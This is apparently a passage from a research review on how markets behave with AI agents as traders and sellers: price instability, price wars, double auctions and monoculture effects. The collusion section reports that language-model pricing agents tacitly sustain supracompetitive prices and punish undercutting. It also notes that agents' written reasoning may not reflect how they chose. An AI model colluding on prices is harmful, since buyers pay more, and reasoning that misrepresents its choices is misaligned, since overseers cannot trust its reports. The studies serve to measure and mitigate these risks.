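Good 1 costs twice as much as the others, but supply equals demand for it, so nothing pushes its price down. Person 1's high income drives up the price of good 2. That makes person 2 richer, which drives up the price of good 3, and person 3 then does the same for good 1. The high price keeps moving from one good to the next forever. Scarf proved this by showing that p₁² + p₂² + p₃² and p₁p₂p₃ both stay constant. Here they equal 6 and 2. At the equilibrium with the same sum of squares, the product would be about 2.83, so prices can never reach it.

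Scarf built further examples with less extreme preferences and thought instability was probably common. *Global instability in experimental general equilibrium* (2004) reports that when human traders bought and sold in a laboratory version of Scarf's original example, average prices orbited in the predicted direction, and that they converged in versions where the theory predicted convergence. These results are evidence against the possible objection that real prices do not follow this adjustment rule.

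More capable traders would not remove this instability, because Scarf's three people already maximise their utility. In the 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Debreu showed that the combined excess demand of rational people can take almost any form, so individual rationality is not enough to make a market stable.

### Sellers who learn from profits

Scarf's process doesn't specify who changes prices. If sellers learn from their own profits, the outcome also depends on their learning rule. *Learning in Markets* (Cheung, Leonardos and Piliouras, 2021) compares a greedy rule with one that follows prices.

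Suppose two firms make a good at a cost of 1 per unit, and buyers always spend a total of 1 on it, so the price is 1 divided by total output. In the Nash equilibrium each firm makes 0.25 units and the price is 2. Under the greedy rule, gradient ascent, each firm changes its output every round by η times its marginal profit. If both start with the same output x, the next output is

x + η(1/(4x) − 1).

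With η = 0.75, output per firm starts at 0.30 and then goes to 0.18, 0.50, 0.12, 0.88, 0.35, 0.14, 0.75 and 0.25, while the price swings between about 0.57 and 4. The last output is almost exactly at equilibrium by chance. Close to equilibrium, each round doubles the gap between output and equilibrium and reverses its sign, so output soon moves away again.

Cheung and colleagues proved that this rule is chaotic in this example for any step size η of at least 0.75. With n firms, the threshold shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. If steps were below 0.5, the two firms would return to equilibrium after a small disturbance, but no one in an open market can make every firm take small steps.

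Under the alternative, proportional response, each firm spends on producing each good what it earned from that good in the last round, up to the limit of its capital. The firm ignores its own effect on the price. Cheung and colleagues proved that this rule converges to the market equilibrium if every firm starts by investing something in every good. In the two-firm example, the price falls to cost in a single round. Both firms then make no profit, and either could gain by producing less, so they would have little reason to keep to the rule. Proportional response suits markets of many small firms, where the market equilibrium is also close to a Nash equilibrium.

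### A town where owners rarely changed prices

Both rules respond to the market every round, which language-model agents may not do. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, placed 100 of them in a simulation of Lakeside, a tourist district of Pokhara in Nepal. The agents earned wages and bought food, and some owned businesses whose prices and wages they could set. The software tracked every rupee. To test a twelvefold difference in demand, Regmi and colleagues compared separate two-week runs with few and many tourists:

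| | Few tourists | Many tourists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrivals per hour | 0.5 | 6.0 | 12 |
| Business revenue (rupees) | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
| Businesses with any sales | 304 | 458 | 1.50 |
| Revenue per active business | 953 | 2,922 | 3.07 |
| Wages paid | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |
| Menu items repriced | 0.27% | 0.32% | not significant |

Extra demand spread to more businesses and raised revenue at each of them, but hardly any of that money reached workers, and few menu prices changed. Across 3,981 menu items, owners changed about a dozen prices per run. Agents used the price-setting tool about 18 times in some 28,000 tool calls.

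This is weaker evidence against price adjustment than it looks. Residents' attempts to buy things failed about 13 per cent of the time whether tourists were few or many, so the extra visitors don't seem to have caused shortages. The standard account does not predict that prices will rise without a shortage. Owners may have passed up profits, but it isn't clear that they left a market out of balance. Regmi and colleagues acknowledge that the study's design made prices sticky, and they did not test whether reminding owners of their options would change the result.

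They also gave 5,000 rupees to 20 randomly chosen agents. Thirteen simulated days later, the recipients still held 96.7 per cent of it. By two estimates, the recipients spent 3 to 4 per cent, compared with 20 to 50 per cent in studies of human households, although 13 days is a short time to spend a windfall. Unspent money adds no demand, so even owners who watched demand closely would have had little to respond to.

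When Regmi and colleagues replaced the model behind the agents, Qwen3.8-27B, with gpt-oss-20b, every outcome they compared changed. Median wealth fell by 22.9 per cent, and 62.4 per cent more agents moved between fifths of the wealth distribution. Failed economic actions more than doubled, so some of the difference may come from trouble using the tools rather than different economic choices. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on economic outcomes, but only six pairs of runs tested this.

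Agents' wealth ranks changed more in longer runs of the simulated town. The correlation between their first and final ranks was 0.964 after two weeks, 0.832 after 12 weeks and 0.752 after 26. The 12-week figure comes from four runs and the 26-week figure from only one, but every 12-week run showed more movement than every two-week run. An economy that is changing slowly can therefore appear to be in equilibrium in a short simulation.

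### Sellers who undercut one another into bankruptcy

Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) found the opposite problem in *Agent Bazaar*. Five firms run by language models sold the same good for 365 simulated days. Each unit cost the firms $1. Each firm started with $500 and paid $2 a day in overheads plus a daily tax of 5 per cent on its cash. About 30 customers arrived each day, and each bought from the cheapest of a few randomly chosen firms.

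When customers compared three firms, sellers using Gemini 3 Flash cut prices below cost, and 87 per cent of them went bankrupt. The bankruptcy rate was 67 per cent for GPT 5.4 and zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The average price ended at 1.94 times cost in the Claude markets, but at about 3.5 times cost in the Gemini and GPT markets, because the surviving firms no longer had much competition.

The rules of this market make it hard for five firms to survive even if none sells below cost. If all five charge different prices, their shares of customers depend only on how many firms each customer compares:

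| Firms compared | Cheapest | Second | Third | Fourth | Dearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Three | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Five | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A firm that sells nothing runs out of money after about 51 days. As firms close, customers who compare three firms see a larger share of those that remain. Once only three are left, the cheapest gets every sale. A shared price of $1.33 would cover every firm's overheads if each customer bought one unit and the firms split sales evenly. But any firm could take most customers by charging a cent less, so the shared price is not an equilibrium.

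Karten and colleagues tried prompting firms to hold their prices above cost whatever their rivals did. When customers saw only one firm each, giving this instruction to three of the five firms cut the bankruptcy rate to 20 per cent or less for every model. When customers compared three firms, Gemini's rate fell to 7 per cent, but only when all five firms had the instruction. When customers compared all five, the rate stayed above 65 per cent for every model, even when every firm had the instruction, because small differences between prices above cost still leave all but the cheapest firm without customers (see the table).

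The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. The score was based on measures such as survival, price stability and profit. After training, market survival rose from 21 to 87 per cent and prices settled near $2. The trained model ranked first of 20 on a composite score of market health, ahead of much larger models.

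Karten and colleagues also report that survival among competitors without the stabilising instruction rose from zero to 68 per cent, and conclude that one trained firm can stabilise a market. The starting figure is hard to interpret because the earliest training markets contained only firms that had the instruction. Training runs lasted 32 days, and at the charges above a firm could survive that long by doing nothing. The training stopped firms from losing money quickly, but the results do not show that they could survive a year of competition against rivals that were also learning.

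### Traders who miss good deals

Many exchanges use a double auction, in which buyers submit bids, sellers submit asks, and a trade happens when a bid meets an ask. In Vernon Smith's experiments, human traders using this format came close to competitive prices. Later simulations showed that even programs that bid at random realise most of the available gains from trade, provided they cannot trade at a loss.

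*Social welfare and price discovery in double auction markets* (Pennanen, 2026) proves that trades and prices approach a competitive equilibrium over repeated rounds if each trader bids the price that would leave them no better or worse off. Each round leaves nobody worse off and reduces the gains still available from trade. The equilibrium isn't necessarily the one implied by the traders' original holdings. Traders break the assumption of honest bids if they try to get a better deal by bidding less than a good is worth to them.

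Language models do so persistently. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated Smith's 1962 experiment with 11 buyers and 11 sellers. The equilibrium was six trades a round at $2.

| Traders | Trades per round | Price dispersion, first to fifth round | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.3 to 5.4 | 24.7% to 28.1% | 58 to 83% |
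| GPT-5.4 | 2.2 to 3.8 | 20.1% to 15.6% | 36 to 67% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.5 to 6.2 | 27.6% to 11.7% | 79 to 91% |
| Humans | 5 to 7 | 11.8% to 3.5% | not reported |

*Dispersion measures how far prices typically were from $2, as a percentage of $2.*

Most offers improved on the last one by a single cent. At that pace, closing a $1 gap takes 100 offers, and a round has 300 turns. GPT-5.4 agents usually waited to trade until the gap had almost closed, and many rounds ended before that happened. Struski and colleagues acknowledge that more turns might have produced more trades, but a slow market still loses gains from trade in the meantime. The smallest model came closest to the human pattern, though Struski and colleagues do not determine why. Its buyers often made larger concessions, but Gemini agents accepted even wider gaps and still realised less of the possible gains.

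*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 markets, each with three buyers and three sellers, all copies of one model. Each trader submitted only one price, so time pressure cannot explain the results. The software paired the highest bid with the lowest ask, then the next highest with the next lowest, and let a pair trade at the midpoint if the bid was at least as high as the ask. In one condition, traders knew how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost. In another, called full disclosure, they also knew the exact figures.

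Full disclosure reduced the gains from trade for nine of the ten models, with Gemini 3.7 Flash the exception:

| Model | Gains with rankings only | Gains with full disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

The bids and asks still matched the right buyers with the right sellers. If every profitable pair had traded, each model would have realised more than 99 per cent of the possible gains. But sellers asked for more above their costs in all ten models, and buyers bid further below their values in nine. Suppose a buyer values a good at 80 and a seller can make it for 40. If each knows the other's figure, the seller might ask for 70 and the buyer might bid 50. The bid is then below the ask, so they don't trade and lose a combined gain of 40.

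This is consistent with game theory. If both sides name the same price anywhere between 40 and 80, neither can gain by changing it alone, so every such price is a Nash equilibrium. Full disclosure shows each side how much it could hope to gain, but not which of these prices the other will choose. Losses were largest where even the least valuable worthwhile trade offered wide gains, which fits this explanation because it left a wider range of prices to disagree about. All six pairings of different models that Erdogan and colleagues tried also did worse under full disclosure, by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points. All runs used low reasoning effort, so models that reason for longer might do better.

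The trading rules also matter. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) gave agents built on four 2025 models the same values and costs under five sets of rules. The agents realised 88.6 per cent of possible gains when software collected sealed bids and asks and matched them all at once. They realised 71.5 per cent in a continuous double auction, where they arrived one at a time, and 56.4 per cent in one-to-one bargaining. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 100 per cent with sealed bids and asks but 35.2 per cent in the continuous auction, so results under one set of rules are a poor guide to results under another.

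### Which assumption fails in each case

The theory assumes that participants revise their choices when conditions change, an assumption so basic that it is rarely stated. The rigid prices in the town violate it, and proofs of convergence don't apply to a seller who almost never reconsiders a price.

Sellers in Agent Bazaar do respond to one another, but each is large enough that one price cut can take most of the customers from four rivals. Bankrupt firms also never return, so a later rise in prices cannot restore the original market.

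The missed trades come mainly from wrong beliefs about other participants. Under full disclosure, traders knew every value and cost in the market but still misjudged what the other side would bid or ask. In Struski and colleagues' slower auction, traders wrongly expected a better offer to arrive before the round ended.

Scarf's traders make none of these mistakes, so prices could keep circling in an economy like Scarf's even if better models fixed all three failures. A remedy for one failure can make another worse. Training sellers to hold their prices steady helps stop a price war, but it would make prices in the town even less responsive. In Agent Bazaar, fewer firms went bankrupt when each customer could see only one seller, but firms using GPT 5.4 with the stabilising instruction then charged 2.57 to 2.96 times cost.

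## Do AI sellers settle on competitive or collusive prices?

The sellers in Agent Bazaar sometimes cut prices below cost and sometimes kept them near twice cost for a simulated year. Economists call a price supracompetitive if it is above what one-shot competition would produce, and tacit collusion is when sellers sustain such a price without any agreement. Game theory doesn't settle whether AI sellers will tacitly collude, because a repeated market has many equilibria, some competitive and some not.

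### Why repeated pricing has many equilibria

Suppose n sellers offer identical goods that cost each of them the same to produce, and all buyers go to the cheapest seller. If the sellers set prices only once, the incentive to undercut each other brings the equilibrium price down to cost, or within a cent or two of it.

If the sellers meet every period, each must also consider how the others will react. Let M be a monopolist's profit per period, and let the discount factor δ be the value today of one unit of profit next period. Suppose all sellers charge the monopoly price until somebody undercuts it, after which they all charge cost forever. A seller who keeps to the monopoly price earns M/n in every period, which is worth (M/n)/(1 − δ) in total. A seller who undercuts earns almost M once and nothing afterwards. Keeping to the price is at least as good if

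(M/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ M, or equivalently δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Two sellers therefore need a discount factor δ of at least 0.5, and ten sellers need at least 0.9. M cancels out, so the same condition supports every price between cost and the monopoly price. Charging cost forever is also an equilibrium for any δ.

Frequent repricing makes this condition easy to meet. With interest at 5 per cent a year, a seller who changes prices daily has a discount factor of about 0.9999, which in theory is high enough to sustain collusion among more than 7,000 sellers. In practice, sellers must also settle on the same high price without discussing it, and notice when someone undercuts it.

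Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, derive how much detection matters. Let D be a seller's profit in the period when it undercuts, C its profit while everyone keeps to the high price, N its profit under competition, and ρ the chance that its rival detects the undercut. The condition becomes

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − C + ρ(C − N)).

For two sellers of identical goods, the right-hand side is 1/(1 + ρ). If half of all undercuts go unnoticed, the sellers need a discount factor of 0.67 instead of 0.5.

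### From Q-learning to language models

In 2020, Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello tested pairs of Q-learning algorithms in a simulated market with slightly different products. Each algorithm kept an estimate Q(s, p) of the long-run profit from charging price p after seeing s, the prices of the previous period. After every period it updated the estimate:

Q(s, p) ← (1 − α)Q(s, p) + α(profit + δ × the highest estimate in the new state),

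where α sets how quickly new results replace old ones. According to Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, the algorithms learned supracompetitive prices without communicating. They also punished price cuts and then returned to the high price. Later researchers disputed whether such results come from coordination or from algorithms that stop exploring too early.

In a field study of local pairs of German petrol stations, Assad and colleagues found that margins rose after both stations adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

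*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) points out that Q-learning algorithms need long training and that competitors may be able to exploit them, which limits the threat they pose in practice. Language models don't need that training. Fish and colleagues placed GPT-4 agents in the market that Calvano and colleagues had built and gave them a short instruction to maximise long-run profit. The agents reached supracompetitive prices within a few dozen periods. They expressed concern about price wars in their written plans, and small changes to the prompt affected how high prices went.

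### Standard algorithms usually compete, eventually

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, used a market where goods are identical and the cheapest seller makes all the sales, which makes high prices harder to sustain. They first tested seven standard learning algorithms in all 28 pairings, including each algorithm against itself, with ten runs of 10 million periods per pairing.

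Sellers chose from a fixed list of prices, and the three lowest counted as competitive because sellers charging the same one of those prices couldn't earn more by undercutting each other. For example, if two sellers both charge two steps above cost, each serves half the market at a margin of two steps. Either could cut its price by one step and serve the whole market at a margin of one step, but it would earn the same. At three or more steps above cost, undercutting by one step earns more.

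Prices ended in the competitive range in 25 of the 28 pairings. Two of the three exceptions involved UCB, an algorithm that favours options whose payoffs are still uncertain. Two copies of UCB kept prices near the maximum. UCB's guarantees rely on each option's payoffs coming from a fixed distribution, which isn't true when a rival is also learning.

Prices took much longer to become competitive when the algorithms had less information. Some algorithms used the rival's price to calculate what every alternative price would have earned. Prices became competitive within 10,000 periods when both sellers used one of these algorithms, but took a median of 600,000 periods when neither did, and several million for some pairings. For a seller that changes its price every hour, 600,000 periods is about 68 years. Eventual competition therefore gives buyers little protection unless algorithms learn mostly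 in simulation or reprice very quickly.

Low regret does not guarantee competitive prices either. Some coarse correlated equilibria in this market have prices above the competitive level, so algorithms with no regret in the usual sense could keep prices high. In an ordinary correlated equilibrium, however, no seller earns more than the margin of a single price step. Two algorithms must therefore end up pricing near cost if they meet a stricter standard, under which neither could have gained by replacing every use of one price with another.

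### What language-model sellers can see

Bichler and colleagues then tested two ways of using a language model as a seller. In the full-history version, the model received every recent price, including its rival's, and set one price each period. In the summary version, it received only a summary of its own results. Every 25 or 50 periods it assigned probabilities to the possible prices, and software used those probabilities to draw a price each period.

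Two full-history sellers kept prices high even when their goods were identical, while two summary sellers drove prices down to the competitive range. Buyers kept 15 per cent of the total gains from trade with the full-history sellers and 95 per cent with the summary sellers.

To find out why, the researchers changed one feature of the full-history version at a time, in a market with slightly different products. They measured prices on an index from 0 (the one-shot equilibrium) to 1 (the monopoly price). Asking for probabilities instead of a single price left prices at the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the index, as did summarising the history. With the complete summary version, the index was 0.13. Each variant had only five runs and results varied widely, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

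This fits the detection condition, since a seller that can't see its rival's price has trouble telling whether the rival has undercut it. The agents' written notes are also consistent with this. With full histories and visible prices, 96 to 99 per cent of notes discussed the rival, compared with 3 to 6 per cent when the model received summaries and no rival prices. Full-history sellers sometimes rejected a profitable undercut because it might lead the rival to charge less later. Bichler and colleagues warn that such notes may not reflect how a model actually chose its price.

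Firms could have a reason to adopt these sellers even where prices stay low. The summary version with updates every 25 periods earned 71 to 72 per cent of the two sellers' combined profit over 2,000 periods against four standard algorithms, mainly by undercutting them while they were still learning.

A language-model seller can lead some rivals up to a high price, but a rival that keeps undercutting it can take most of the profit and sometimes bring the price down. A full-history language model faced two other opponents. The first was a simple rule that raised its price after a sale and lowered it after a period without one. The language model matched the rule's price from period 3 onwards, and both reached the maximum price by period 21. The second was coin betting, a well-informed learning algorithm, which priced a step or two below the language model's high price and took 71 per cent of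 profits over 300 periods. After about 200 periods the language model abandoned the high price, and both prices fell.

### Markets that keep cycling

Real competitors would probably not all set up their models the same way, so Bichler and colleagues mixed sellers that read the full history with sellers that read a summary and assigned probabilities every period. The highest possible price was 0.36, and with two sellers any price up to about 0.13 counted as competitive.

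| Sellers | Average price, last 100 periods | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| One of each, both seeing rival prices | 0.36 | Full-history seller stays at the maximum; the other often undercuts by one step |
| One of each, summary seller not seeing rival prices | 0.26 | Prices repeatedly rise and fall |
| Three full-history | 0.26 | Prices repeatedly collapse and recover |
| Four full-history | 0.36 | All at the maximum from period 74 |
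| One full-history, two summary | 0.11 to 0.12 | Close to competitive |

*One run of 300 periods for each set-up.*

In the cycling markets, one seller posts a high price and others profit by charging slightly less. The high-priced seller then cuts its price to win back customers before raising it again. These cycles were still going when the runs ended, but one run of 300 periods cannot show whether they would last. Single runs also cannot show that four sellers hold a high price more easily than three.

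Bichler and colleagues do not call these patterns equilibria, because they did not test whether a seller could have earned more by behaving differently while its rivals kept responding as before. In the top row of the table, the summary seller probably could have. In the last 100 periods, it matched the maximum price two-thirds of the time and split the sales. The rest of the time, it charged one step less and took the whole market, and the full-history seller did not react. Unless more frequent cuts would have provoked a response, the summary seller would have earned more by undercutting every time.

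### Does variety among sellers bring prices down?

These mixed markets had too few runs to settle whether variety helps buyers. Two larger studies appear to give opposite answers.

Keppo and colleagues studied pairs of sellers built on the open model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The competitive price was $1.47 and the monopoly price $1.92. The prompt gave patient sellers a discount factor of 0.95 and short-sighted sellers a discount factor of 0. Collusion at the monopoly price requires a discount factor of at least about 0.39 in this market. They ran each pairing ten times and repeated the main comparisons with GPT-5 mini, using five runs each.

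| Pair of sellers | Price compared with competitive level, DeepSeek | Same, GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | +22% | +57% |
| Both short-sighted | about 0% | −29% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | +10% | +36% |
| Both patient, one unable to see rival's prices | +7% | +42% |

Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences in patience and information weaken collusion. When a patient DeepSeek seller was paired with a Q-learning algorithm, prices stayed within 2 to 8 per cent of the competitive level, and the two did not converge within 1,000 periods. Pairing it with a smaller model from the same family made almost no difference to prices, which were 21 per cent above the competitive level, but the pair took more than twice as long to converge.

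Lee instead varied the model's developer and gave every seller the same instructions. Four sellers competed using cheap models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, with reasoning set to the minimum. Lee ran each of 11 combinations 20 times, for 200 periods per run. In the table below, the collusion index is 0 if profits equal those of one-shot competition and 1 if they equal a monopolist's.

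| Models in the market | Collusion index | Average of the same models on their own | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 0.79 | | 19 |
| Gemini only | 0.72 | | 19 |
| DeepSeek only | 0.24 | | 14 |
| GPT only | −0.15 | | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | 14 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | 16 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | 1 |
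| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 0.40 | 5 |

The index averaged 0.31 across all mixed markets and 0.40 across single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adding Gemini seemed to raise profits whichever model it joined, but the individual differences between paired markets were not statistically reliable after correction for multiple tests. Gemini sellers always opened at 3.00, well above the monopoly price of 2.05. Both Gemini and Claude sellers largely stopped reacting to rivals after about 30 periods, so markets that started with high prices tended to keep them.

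In Lee's paired markets, two of the four sellers ran on Gemini. When only one seller did, half the runs ended close to competitive prices. These results support a narrower claim than Lee's conclusion that a single participant determines the level of prices.

The two studies disagree much less than their conclusions suggest, because they use different comparisons. Lee compares each mixed market with the average of the single-model markets it combines. By that standard, differences in patience did not lower prices in Keppo and colleagues' experiments either. Two patient DeepSeek sellers averaged prices 22 per cent above the competitive level and two short-sighted ones about 0, so the midpoint is 11 per cent, and the mixed pair averaged 10. With GPT-5 mini, the midpoint is 14 per cent and the mixed pair averaged 36. Replacing a patient seller with a short-sighted one lowered prices because it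 made the sellers less patient on average, and there is no sign that the difference between them lowered prices further.

The effect of unequal information may likewise come from a seller having less information, rather than from the inequality itself. Keppo and colleagues did not test a case where neither seller could see rival prices, so their results cannot separate the two explanations. Bichler and colleagues found that hiding rival prices lowered the index sharply even when both sellers were set up identically.

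In both studies, price stability depended on which sellers were in the market. A rival that keeps changing its price can prevent a stable price, as the Q-learning algorithm did in Keppo and colleagues' study. In Lee's study, prices settled in 11 of 100 runs with GPT sellers and in 102 of 120 runs without them. Unstable prices can still be high. In GPT-only markets, the average price was 2.62, which was high enough to drive buyers away, so the low index reflects lost sales rather than competition.

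Prices can also be stable without being an equilibrium of the one-shot game. In four of the 20 Gemini-only runs, all the sellers stayed at 3.00, where each earned about 0.03 per period. A seller that cut its price to 2.00 would have earned about 0.49. Even under permanent competition, each would have earned more (0.08), so the usual threat of a return to competition cannot explain why they didn't cut prices. The agents nevertheless described the situation as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

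Keppo and colleagues also varied the number of patient sellers. They report that prices with five sellers were only 3 per cent above the competitive level, but they compared every market with the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as sellers join, so a fairer comparison uses the benchmarks for the actual number of sellers, calculated here from their demand formula.

| Sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Observed price | Share of the way from competition to monopoly |
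|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 73% |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 100% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 42% |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 26% |

Prices moved towards the competitive level with four and five sellers, but even with five they remained about 15 per cent above it. That is probably an underestimate, because it is based on the lowest price any of the five charged in the last period.

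### Trading algorithms: threats and faulty learning

In finance, *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes tacit collusion as the leading concern about AI traders. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found two quite different ways it could arise.

They simulated two Q-learning traders who know an asset's true value. The traders profit by buying when the asset is cheap, but each one's purchases raise the price for both. The two growers who shared a market faced the same problem. In equilibrium each brought 4 tonnes and earned 16, but each would have earned 18 if both had brought 3. Full collusion would raise the traders' profits by the same 12.5 per cent. When random trading by others was low, they captured about three-quarters of that gain, so they earned roughly 10 per cent more than under competition.

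They did this with price-trigger strategies, in which each trader places small orders after a near-normal price and large orders after an unusual one. The large orders act as a punishment because they reduce both traders' profits. Dou and colleagues explain how algorithms that know nothing about each other could learn such a strategy. During early random exploration, large orders earn more than small ones, so both traders start out using them. This produces extreme prices and low profits, so each algorithm lowers its estimate of what it can earn after an extreme price. Placing a large order after a normal price leads to an extreme price, so the algorithm lowers its estimate for that order too, until small orders look better. Both traders then place small orders after normal prices but still place large ones after extreme prices.

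The researchers tested this explanation by forcing one trader to place a larger order for a single period. That trader gained at the other's expense, and in the next period both traded heavily and lost money. When the researchers removed the last price from the algorithms' inputs, the extra profits disappeared.

Threats of this kind stop working when prices are too noisy to reveal what the other trader did. The trading algorithms still earned more than they would have under competition, because of a bias in how they learned. Suppose a large order earns 10 on average but can lose 40 on a bad day, while a small order reliably earns 8. One bad day can push the algorithm's estimate for large orders below 8. It then stops placing them, so it never corrects the estimate. A lucky day causes no lasting error, because the algorithm keeps placing large orders and the estimate comes back down. Over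 time, both algorithms stop placing large orders, even without a threat.

When the researchers forced a trader to place a larger order in this noisier market, that trader's profit rose and the other trader did not react. A trader could have earned more by continuing to trade heavily, so this outcome is not a Nash equilibrium. It lasts only because each algorithm misestimates the profit from actions it no longer tries. The extra profits grew with the amount of noise and with α, the weight on recent results. Patience, which matters when threats sustain collusion, had little effect.

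A better algorithm should therefore break up this second kind of collusion. Dou and colleagues think firms would avoid introducing one, because rivals would follow and everyone's profits would fall. But the first firm to switch would gain until its rivals caught up, so holding back would itself be a form of collusion that needs explaining. The simulations also took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle, and both traders used the same algorithm with the same settings.

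Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to using the word "collusion" for behaviour that involves no agreement or intent. Bichler and colleagues avoid the term because it has a specific legal meaning. Brown's objection seems fair for biased learning, in which neither trader responds to the other. Price-trigger strategies are closer to what economists mean by tacit collusion, because punishment keeps the traders from competing. A regulator could not tell the two apart from profits alone, but could by watching what happens after one trader departs from its usual behaviour.

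In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026), learning agents bidding in simulated power markets also sustained supracompetitive outcomes, particularly when network limits restricted supply. The researchers focused on the market conditions most likely to produce collusion, so their results do not show how common collusion would be.

### When both sides of a market gain from a high price

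Sellers who collude normally gain at the buyers' expense, but in *The Invisible Handshake*, Foscari, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2025) show that both sides of a trade in a financial market can benefit from overpricing. One side is a market maker, who stands ready to buy and sell and decides how strongly each trade moves the price. The other is a market taker, who decides how much to trade. Both can benefit because they already own some of the asset and measure their wealth at its current price.

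In this model, a trade takes place at the price that results from it. After each trade, random news multiplies the price by a factor that averages 1, so neither side expects to gain from the trade itself. Each side's expected gain in wealth comes entirely from what it holds:

κ × the current price × the number of units held,

where κ is the average percentage by which trades move the price. Neither side can hold a negative amount, so a positive κ benefits both.

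Suppose the taker buys in half the rounds and sells in the other half. If each purchase raises the price by 2 per cent and each sale lowers it by 1 per cent, κ is 0.5 per cent. After 100 rounds, the price would typically be about 63 per cent higher than news alone would have made it.

Foscari and colleagues proved that a maker and taker who each adjust their behaviour in small steps towards higher expected wealth will reach persistent overpricing in a finite number of rounds. The result also holds if they care about long-run wealth. They don't need to communicate or threaten each other, because the same price rise benefits both.

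These are paper gains, since the holders could not all sell at the inflated price. The result also depends on both sides valuing their holdings at the market price. An investor who valued the asset by its future income would want to sell as the price rose, and enough such selling could stop the drift.

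## What happens when many participants run the same model?

Participants that run the same model can move together without communicating, even when this hurts all of them. A population is a monoculture if its members make similar choices because they share a model, training data or inputs.

In a Nash equilibrium, players who randomise do so independently. Mori and Johnson's game has three agents and one place. An agent wins if it requests the place and nobody else does, or if it holds back while the other two both request it. In equilibrium, each agent requests the place half the time and wins a quarter of the rounds. If the three are copies whose random choices always match, each still requests it half the time, but either all of them request it or none does, so all three lose every round. Any one of them could win every round by doing the opposite of the other two, so the group is not in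 equilibrium even though each agent uses the equilibrium probabilities.

### Why a bigger crowd does not cancel a shared error

Averaging over a crowd also depends on its members choosing independently. Suppose a city wants a share q of n delivery vans to take the bridge instead of the tunnel, and each van's software picks the bridge with probability q. Let f be the share that actually takes the bridge, and let r be the correlation between any two vans' choices, which is 0 if they choose independently and 1 if they always make the same choice.

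Count a van's choice as 1 for the bridge and 0 for the tunnel. Each choice then has variance q(1 − q), and each pair of choices has covariance r·q(1 − q). The variance of the total is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, since each pair counts twice. Dividing by n² gives the expected squared error of the share:

E[(f − q)²] = q(1 − q)/n × (1 + (n − 1)r).

For q = 1/3, the error depends on n and r as follows:

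| Number of agents | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.056 | 0.072 | 0.222 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.024 | 0.222 |
| 10,000 | 0.00002 | 0.022 | 0.222 |

If choices are independent, the error shrinks towards zero as the group grows, but if r is above zero, the error never falls below r·q(1 − q). At r = 0.1, an unlimited number of vans would typically miss the target by about 15 percentage points, the same as ten independent vans. In a financial market, the same correlation could lead many agents to sell at once.

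### Four agents and one identifier

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, tested almost exactly this case with groups of four language-model agents, all running the same model. Each agent decided whether to participate, without communicating, and the group's goal was to minimise the expected value of (f − 1/3)². The prompt did not include the group's size or an instruction to choose randomly. It included an irrelevant subject line and, in most versions, an identifier, which is a long string of digits that software uses to label an agent or a record.

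The agents used the identifier as a source of randomness. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash mostly read it as a number and participated if it was in the lowest third of the possible range. This is a reasonable solution for a single agent, because random identifiers fall in that range a third of the time. GPT-6 Sol did not follow the rule when the researchers switched off its reasoning, so the rule seems to come from its reasoning about the problem.

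| What the four prompts contained | Agents participating | Squared error | Unanimous groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different random identifier for each agent | 36% / 30% | 0.041 / 0.047 | 13% / 20% |
| The same random identifier for all four | 36% / 32% | 0.211 / 0.192 | 91% / 88% |
| Different identifiers created in the same millisecond | 95% / 93% | 0.385 / 0.368 | 78% / 73% |
| A different random number for each agent | 33% / 33% | 0.051 / 0.051 | 20% / 20% |
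| No identifier | 24% / 0% | 0.067 / 0.111 | 39% / 100% |

*GPT-6 Sol / Gemini 3.8 Flash, with 64 groups of four for each version.*

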